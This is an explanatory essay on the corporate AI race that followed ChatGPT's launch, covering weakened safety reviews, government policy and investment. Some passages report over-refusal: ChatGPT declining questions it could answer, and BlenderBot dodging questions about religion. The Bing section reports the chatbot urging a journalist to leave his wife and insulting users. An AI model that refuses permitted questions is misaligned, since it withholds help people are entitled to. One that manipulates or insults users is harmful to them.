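# How the release of ChatGPT set companies racing and governments talking about AI safety

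## Before November 2022: what companies held back and what governments planned

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released it free on the web on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, other companies were rushing to release competing products. Governments reacted more slowly. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments were also competing with one another, although they are usually pictured as talking while companies sped up.

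How much ChatGPT contributed to the race between companies and the government talks on AI safety depends on what was already in place. Several companies had built similar systems but mostly had not released them to the public. Governments had plans for AI, but had written them with other kinds of software in mind.

### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. To predict well, a model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and style, but that does not make it an assistant. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", a model trained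 only to predict text may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quiz questions on the web often come in lists.

OpenAI's researchers had a method for closing that gap months before the launch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how they had turned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, which did what users asked. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model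 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training on human feedback improved the answers more than making the model larger would have. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of equal size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks where the model should have used only the text it was given, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

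OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT for conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies, as OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. With the new tuning, when a user mentioned Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, whereas InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to come. But OpenAI listed false, plausible-sounding answers first among the chatbot's limitations and admitted that they were hard to fix. The reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training for more caution made the model decline questions that it could answer correctly.

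### What Google had and why it kept it in

Google had announced its own conversational language model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that they trained the largest version, which had 137 billion parameters, on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text, again by predicting the next token. They then tuned it with human judgements, using a different method from OpenAI's. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and others rated its replies. The researchers used such labels to teach the system to discard unsafe candidate replies and rank the rest. LaMDA could also consult a search system, a translator and a calculator before it answered, which ChatGPT could not do at its launch.

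Other laboratories were close to OpenAI. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned from human feedback and could look things up online, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Meta and Amazon also had large language models, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, was holding back its own chatbot, Claude. Outsiders could not run these systems side by side, so calling them comparable is a judgement more about their design and scale than about measured performance.

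The public saw LaMDA only through three narrow demonstrations in an app, AI Test Kitchen, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022). Google also let some authors try a writing tool that ran on the model. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, told O'Brien that neither this tool nor ChatGPT came close to a human as a literary assistant (*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, 2023).

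The best evidence for why Google limited public access is an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, its vice president of research, gave O'Brien four weeks before ChatGPT came out, when he had no rival's success to explain away. He said that Google did not want people to produce text and images "en masse without any controls", and that driving such a change would not be responsible. Google's own measurements gave him some grounds for concern. Thoppilan and colleagues had found that enlarging LaMDA alone improved its safety and factual support much less than the quality of its conversation, and that even after tuning, its safety and factual support fell short of human level.

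Google was also concerned about its reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, answered that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur magazine, which relayed a CNBC report. As an example of an error, Dean cited a chatbot telling people that elephants lay the largest eggs. Google had already been embarrassed that year when an engineer, whom it later fired, published a conversation in which LaMDA claimed to have feelings.

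Google also had a lot to lose from releasing a product that was often wrong, because people relied on its search engine for answers that were usually right. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, about 60% of Google's income. OpenAI, with projected revenue of under $30 million for the year, had very little to lose. It is natural to infer that this is why Google held back, as outside analysts did, but Google's executives did not give this as their reason, at least in these exchanges.

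Three years later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering account. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a public conversation at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people "because chatbots say dumb things". He also said, as Ghahramani and Dean had not, that Google had underinvested. Its researchers had published the transformer, the network design on which all these models rest, in 2017, but by Brin's account the company did not take it seriously enough to pay for the computing power needed to scale it up. Safety concerns are therefore at most part of why Google held back, since they do not explain the underinvestment.

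### Competition before the launch

The companies were rivals despite Google's reluctance. Kahn traces OpenAI's origins to a dinner in July 2015, where Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others discussed founding a laboratory because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, might monopolise the most powerful AI.

Microsoft's entry shows the same fear. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange of 12 June 2019 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discusses how far the company had fallen behind. Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI laboratories while they were competing at game-playing "stunts", but he became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Microsoft had the design of BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, but needed about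 six months to reproduce it because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott saw that a measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and that auto-complete in Gmail was getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

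Satya Nadella replied the same day, copying in the chief financial officer, and said the email explained "why I want us to do this". In July 2019 Microsoft announced an investment of $1 billion in OpenAI. The exchange became public only through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, with long passages blacked out. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, probably overstates its effect in crediting it with setting off Microsoft's spending on AI. Nadella's wording suggests he already favoured the plan, and Kahn reports that Altman had flown to Seattle several times to show him OpenAI's models. The email does establish that, more than three years before ChatGPT, Microsoft's leaders wanted to spend because a rival was ahead.

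Here, "race" means a contest in which each party speeds up because it expects to lose if a rival gets there first. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI is an example. It also pushed OpenAI towards products. Some former employees told Kahn that pressure to concentrate on language models grew after the investment, partly because such models could earn money soon.

In a race to the bottom, competitors cut safety checks to save time. OpenAI's handling of its image generator, DALL-E 2, in 2022 may be a small example. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had limited access for fear of misuse, then opened the tool up as soon as two competitors, Midjourney and Stability AI, released theirs. OpenAI disputes this and says it widened access only after careful testing. Such a charge is hard to prove because a company might widen access at the same moment whether it was responding to pressure or had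 finished its tests.

Companies did not yet face such pressure over chatbots. Scott's worries in 2019 were about data centres, search results and email. As long as no large company offered the public an open-ended chatbot, none lost customers by not releasing one.

### What governments had planned

Britain, which would later host the first AI safety summit, had chosen to regulate AI lightly. In July 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, presented a plan for digital regulation as "pro-innovation" and as a use of the freedom that came with leaving the European Union. Later that year, ministers published a National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how existing regulators would each deal with AI at the point of use in their own sector.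 The government promised to consider alternatives, either removing some rules or writing new ones across all sectors. It worried mainly about bias, opaque decisions and lost jobs. A section near the end of the strategy discussed catastrophic risks and proposed future work.

A further paper in July 2022 set out the method. Regulators were to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new obligations. Ministers repeated that they wanted to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". It was doubtful whether the regulators could do even this. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found that they lacked expertise and money and coordinated poorly. Britain also had three prime ministers that year. Boris Johnson resigned in the summer, Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Rishi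 Sunak had been in office for only a few weeks when ChatGPT appeared.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the danger of their uses. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. For a longer list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, it would require risk management, documentation and human oversight, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Chatbot providers would only have to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine. The Commission's original text had no rules for general-purpose systems. In November 2022 the draft was still under negotiation, and member states had started to discuss what to do about those systems.

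London and Brussels disagreed about whether to legislate, but both planned to regulate AI according to how it is used. Neither plan suited a model that can draft a contract, mark an essay and write malware for the same user, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for it and nobody can say in advance which risk class it belongs to.

Policymakers in Washington talked mainly about competing with rivals. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and advised caution about regulation. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the US government restricted China's access to the most advanced chips.

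The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in May 2019 on principles that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit of governments in London on AI ethics, but by November 2022 governments had never held a summit on AI safety.

In the autumn of 2022, European governments had proposals for regulating the uses of AI but not much public attention, and they had hardly any proposals on the dangers of the most capable models. They lacked what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts an issue on the public and political agenda. They also lacked a policy window, a limited period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that policy can change. US oil-spill law changed when it had both. Members of Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a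 decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989. For weeks Americans watched pictures of oil-covered birds, and in 1990 Congress, now with public support, passed the Oil Pollution Act.

### What was new on 30 November 2022

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue that a product launch can be a focusing event even though nothing has gone wrong, because an impressive feat draws attention to a technology's potential just as an accident draws attention to its risks. In their view, ChatGPT mattered because it let people try AI for themselves. Earlier models had mostly reached the public as technical papers or through programming interfaces for developers, while ChatGPT had a web page with a text box.

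OpenAI had already released DALL-E, its image generator, to the public, but it got far less discussion than ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that this is because text matters to more people's jobs than images do, machine-written text is harder for readers to spot, and Microsoft's use of ChatGPT in its own products gave it credibility. Microsoft's use cannot explain the attention in the first weeks, because it had not yet begun. They also examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months and found that the conversation grew more critical, mainly because sceptics joined it and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Twitter's users are not representative of the public, but the finding is consistent with a subject spreading beyond the people who already followed it.

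Their description of the launch as a carefully staged spectacle looks wrong, since the people who ran it remember it as low-key. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. The company had tried building specialist chatbots for professionals instead, but it lacked the data for them and released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. It also had a principled reason to release an imperfect system, because it could learn how people would use and misuse the technology only by letting them. It did not expect many users. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a press report that many employees did not notice the launch. Some who did bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people tried it within five days.

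In January 2022, Google's researchers could have described most of the technology behind ChatGPT. Neither they nor OpenAI knew how many people would want to use it despite its errors, but this was clear to every competitor after the first week of December.

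## The launch and the scramble among companies, November 2022 to mid-2023

Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how many people used ChatGPT in its first months. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. UBS took its data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from browser extensions. Willison trusted a lower number more. It came from *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column by Roose (2023), in which two people with knowledge of the figures said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Either number was enough to alarm competitors, given that Instagram had needed nearly a year to reach its first 10 million.

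OpenAI had itself rushed to launch ChatGPT because of a rival, before anyone knew how popular a chatbot could be. In mid-November 2022 the company heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave staff two weeks to get a competing product ready. Until then, managers had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. This account comes from people who spoke anonymously to Reuters, whose report Daily Sabah carried in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so insiders had reasons to shape the story. But Roose had described the same sudden order in February 2023. The account also fits what Kahn heard about ChatGPT being almost a last resort, since OpenAI had nothing better ready when Altman wanted a product at once.

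### Google's "code red"

ChatGPT threatened search advertising, Google's main source of revenue. Carpenter (2022) raised this possibility on 5 December, within a week of the launch, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links does, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. Some Google employees had been writing memos for years proposing to build chat into search, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Reporters interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta for the article.

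On 21 December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had rearranged a series of meetings to deal with the threat from ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the story, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), he had also told research and trust-and-safety teams to work on new prototypes and products for a conference in May. Meyer's *Google's search dominance made it complacent* (2023) noted that Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but did not deny that someone at Google had.

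That month Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019, held several meetings with executives at Pichai's invitation. They reviewed Google's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search, according to two people with knowledge of the meetings. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* excerpts the New York Times story that quoted the two people. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot, according to an internal slide presentation. *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023) mentions the presentation in another extract from the same story. On 20 January, the day the story appeared, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs,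 and Pichai told staff that the cuts would align the company with its highest priorities.

### Bing and Bard

Microsoft was better prepared, because it had started before ChatGPT existed. In the summer of 2022 OpenAI gave Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, a preview of its newest model. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters, and he was so impressed that he pushed every product team to adopt the technology. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April 2023, describes the many products Microsoft released in early 2023 as the result of those plans. ChatGPT's success came months after Nadella's decision and so could not have caused it, but it did show him that the technology had a market and that a competitor was frightened.

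In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* put at $10 billion. On 7 February Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the technology news site The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

The chatbot soon misbehaved. In a two-hour conversation with Roose, who published the transcript on 16 February, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It insulted other users or insisted on obvious errors. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to pick up the user's tone. Both are unsurprising, because the model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far, and a longer odd conversation gives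 it more odd text to continue. Microsoft had either not tested two-hour conversations before releasing the chatbot or not thought the results mattered. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, the model that Google had kept largely to itself. In an advertisement, a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had done that in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google gave a presentation in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100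 billion. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was about to start with outside testers.

People often tell this as a story about the price of one wrong answer, but I doubt investors cared much about telescopes.

Microsoft's demonstration the day before had also contained errors. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found that Bing had misstated figures from the accounts of Gap, the clothing retailer, but Microsoft's shares did not suffer. Google's presentation in Paris had also offered little new. Investors were probably reacting to the prospect that Google would lose search users. Alphabet's shares fell again in April, by more than 3% according to Meyer, when the New York Times reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, under a contract worth about $3 billion a year. If that reading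 is right, shareholders were punishing Google for being behind, and a slower, more careful launch would not have helped.

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. At its conference on 10 May it made Bard available in more than 180 countries and territories. It also said that over 25 products and features now used its latest language model, so it had met the target in the January slides.

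By two accounts, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by months at most. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Pichai had an interest in saying that Google was nearly ready, but Blake Lemoine, the engineer whom Google dismissed after he published his conversation with LaMDA, also told the Washington Post that the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022. ChatGPT had a larger effect on how many teams worked on such products and how urgently they worked.

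### Meta, the start-ups and China

Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, but it drew little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", citing how it changed the subject when users asked about religion. It had still made racist comments. In November 2022 Meta also released Galactica, a model for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT made things up too, but the public forgave it. A Google employee told the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the large companies.

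By January, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster. In February, Meta gave researchers access to a language model, LLaMA, which soon leaked online. The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new product group for generative AI.

Some of the pressure on the large companies came from people who had left them. Google researchers frustrated that their work never became a product had founded or joined start-ups such as Character.AI, Cohere and Adept. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, started Character.AI, where people chat with imaginary figures. He told the Washington Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used feedback from users to improve the system. That is a reason to launch early even without competitors, because users supply data that a company cannot get in its laboratory.

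In China, Baidu, the country's largest search company, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. It showed recorded clips instead of a live demonstration, and its shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10% during the event. Alibaba and the AI company SenseTime presented their own models in April. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* counts these launches as part of the same rush, and their timing supports that. However, the Chinese companies needed government approval before releasing their models to the public, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August.

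In early 2023 Chinese companies were following American ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told the Washington Post that she had expected the pressure on American companies to come from China, but it seemed to be coming from start-ups.

### What happened to the safety checks

Companies can hurry without cutting safety checks, so we can't tell whether this was a race to the bottom without knowing what happened in their safety reviews. The evidence on that is uneven.

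Google's slides listing the 20 products also described a "Green Lane", a fast track for getting AI projects approved by the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical. Teams that developed AI would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and he promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. In a statement that did not dispute the slides, Google spokesperson Lily Lin said that the company continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

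The main source for what reviewers actually did is a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Communications Today, for which reporters spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and saw internal documents. They also heard a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, telling her staff about a meeting after ChatGPT's release. She said Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told research and safety executives that AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns, and added, "Let’s get in line." By her account, he told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

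In March 2023 two reviewers in Gennai's group recommended blocking the release of Bard because they believed it was not ready and made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had "actually added more risks and harms". Outsiders cannot tell which account of the edits is fair, but Gennai herself said that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment, with filters and disclaimers, because of these debates.

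Google's managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", and legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, according to team members who talked to The Information later in 2023. Several hundred people were working on Bard by then, and a company can shorten a review by giving it more staff or moving it to the front of the queue. The one-day reviews, the best-known detail about Google's haste, are therefore weaker evidence of dropped checks than they sound. The same people said that features which might once have taken a quarter to prepare now took a week, and it is harder to believe that nobody dropped any checks to do that.

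About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that the company's planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a program that sometimes gave false answers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and in mid-March 2023 it laid off the rest. Five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. Both the warnings and the first break-up of the team came before ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft was already willing to override its ethicists to beat Google.

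The launch added urgency at Microsoft. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote in an email seen by the New York Times that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". This is the logic of a race to the bottom, although one email does not establish that everyone at Microsoft followed it. Schillace's premise was also doubtful, since Google had dominated search for two decades without having been the first search engine.

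The evidence on Meta is the thinnest. A single employee told the Washington Post about the memos, which contained requests for faster approval but no evidence that Meta granted it. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient but that making the right decisions was the priority. Some of the checks had little to do with safety. Public relations staff reviewed certain projects, and researchers had to say how outsiders might misinterpret their work. Dropping checks like these may lead to more embarrassment for a company without endangering anyone.

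Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how people would misuse them. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out over a paper criticising large language models, doubted that much had changed. She said the people who warned of harm had never had power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." In her view, Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation, and now it had one. Her explanation fits both the years in which Google held back systems such as Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020 and judged too risky to release, and how quickly its reviewers lost the argument in 2023.

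Bing gives some support to OpenAI's case for learning from public use, since Microsoft found the problem with long conversations and limited them within ten days of launch. This worked because the harm was small and visible. Microsoft would have taken longer to find a flaw that emerged over months, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot, which its ethics team had listed among its concerns.

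### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to release Claude in early 2023, once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in TIME, dates the decision not to release it to the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 employees. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

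Any company can say that it cares about safety, so outsiders learn little from the words alone. *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, looks for better evidence in costly signals. These are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through on them. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where governments have to judge whether a rival's promise or threat is sincere. Costly signals are more believable because a sender who did not mean them would be less willing to risk that harm.

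The CSET study distinguished four kinds of costly signal. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. Sunk costs are spent at the start, for example on testing facilities. Installment costs come later, and reducible costs come at the start but can be earned back. The study classed the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue, and it argued that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the comparison.

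The delay worked poorly as a signal because hardly anyone could see it. Anthropic explained the decision publicly in March 2023, when the race had already begun. It had not promised in advance to wait, so it could have released Claude at any time without breaking its word. The delay resembles what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "natural" signals, which outsiders pick up from an organisation going about its business. The paper also warns that the credibility of AI companies is hard to assess because their work is so complex. Outsiders cannot tell whether a start-up of 50 people is holding back a chatbot out of principle or because it lacks the staff and computing power to serve millions of users.

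Amodei claimed in February 2026 that because Anthropic delayed releasing Claude, "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). This assumes that releasing Claude in mid-2022 would have started the race then. It might have, if Claude was as impressive as its makers thought, but Meta's BlenderBot came out that August and didn't start one. The gain is more doubtful still given the Reuters account that OpenAI had been considering March 2023 for its assistant and moved the launch to November 2022 because it heard that Anthropic had a chatbot. If that is true, Anthropic's work brought the launch forward by about three and a half months even though the company released nothing, because OpenAI knew the chatbot existed but could not know how long Anthropic would wait.

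After ChatGPT launched, Anthropic's delay in releasing its own model had no visible effect on any company. Microsoft and Google kept competing, and Anthropic joined them. Amodei described the company's reasoning as "Okay, the arms race has kicked off", which meant it could now release its model. Some critics told Perrigo that Anthropic's frontier models add to the competitive pressure, however good its safety research is. Amodei compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. He said he wanted to change the incentives so that companies no longer faced one.

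Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" because the company lost the lead among consumers. It has not won that lead back. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more users on mobile phones than Claude, Gemini, Grok and two Chinese models combined, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic concentrated on business customers instead and, according to Reuters, pulled ahead with its coding tool in late 2025. By July 2026 it was the world's most valuable start-up, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

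The delay may have brought Anthropic benefits that offset some of what it lost by waiting. Perrigo reports that many people who work on AI safety gave Amodei more credit than Altman because he had withheld Claude. A reputation for caution also helps a company recruit researchers and win over cautious customers. If so, the cost was partly "reducible" in CSET's terms, and the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than the study suggested. But nobody could have counted on those benefits in 2022, and Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

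### OpenAI's "code red"

Three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was defending its lead. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?* On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees to move more resources to ChatGPT. Goldman, citing The Information's report on the memo, writes that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans and other projects.

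ChatGPT was still far more popular. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini. Altman was responding to the trend, as Google had in December 2022, when almost everyone still searched with Google. Falling behind was also riskier for OpenAI than it had been for Google, because OpenAI was spending more than it earned and hoped to raise another $100 billion.

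As Goldman describes it, the memo postponed sources of revenue and did not mention safety reviews, so it is evidence that OpenAI was racing its competitors but not that it was cutting safety work to do so. Altman promised staff that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, would arrive within a week or so. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo.

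## The investment surge and how much of it ChatGPT caused

When OpenAI delayed its advertising plans in December 2025, it was relying on investors to cover its losses. Investors could hardly have done so three years earlier. They put about $2.9 billion into private companies working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2022, compared with $170.9 billion in 2025.

### Three measures of the boom

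| Year | Private investment in generative AI | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.9 | about 155 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 25.2 | about 155 | 14.5 |
| 2024 | under 57 | about 250 | 30.8 |
| 2025 | 170.9 | about 410 | 51.2 |
| 2026 | no full year yet | 720–740 (forecast) | 107.6 |

All figures are in billions of dollars.

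The investment figures come from the yearly AI Index of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts private funding, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, but leaves out takeovers and public share sales. American companies received $163.6 billion of the 2025 total, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round that year.

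Stanford revises its older figures, so the sixtyfold growth since 2022 is approximate. According to New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges*, the 2024 edition of Stanford's report put total corporate AI investment in 2023 at $189.2 billion. The 2026 edition puts it at $201 billion.

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they had spent in all of 2024. The totals for 2022, 2023 and 2025 are added up from the companies' own accounts. Only part of this money goes on AI. Amazon, for instance, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent that quarter. Estimates also differ in what they count. The data firm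 FactSet estimated in July that spending in 2026 would be close to $800 billion, but it included finance leases and customer prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026).

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Its reported data-centre revenue grew about 28-fold, from $3.8 billion in the quarter that ended a month before ChatGPT's launch to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its total revenue in the later quarter was $115.8 billion.

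Adding the three columns would count some of the money two or three times. An investor's dollar may go to OpenAI, which uses it to rent computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia. The overlap is largest between the last two columns. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud data-centre companies, paid $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and most of that presumably also appears in their capital spending. Cloud companies also invest in start-ups. New Electronics lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the largest generative AI investments of 2023. If Stanford counted the whole sum, that deal made up about 40% of the year's total.

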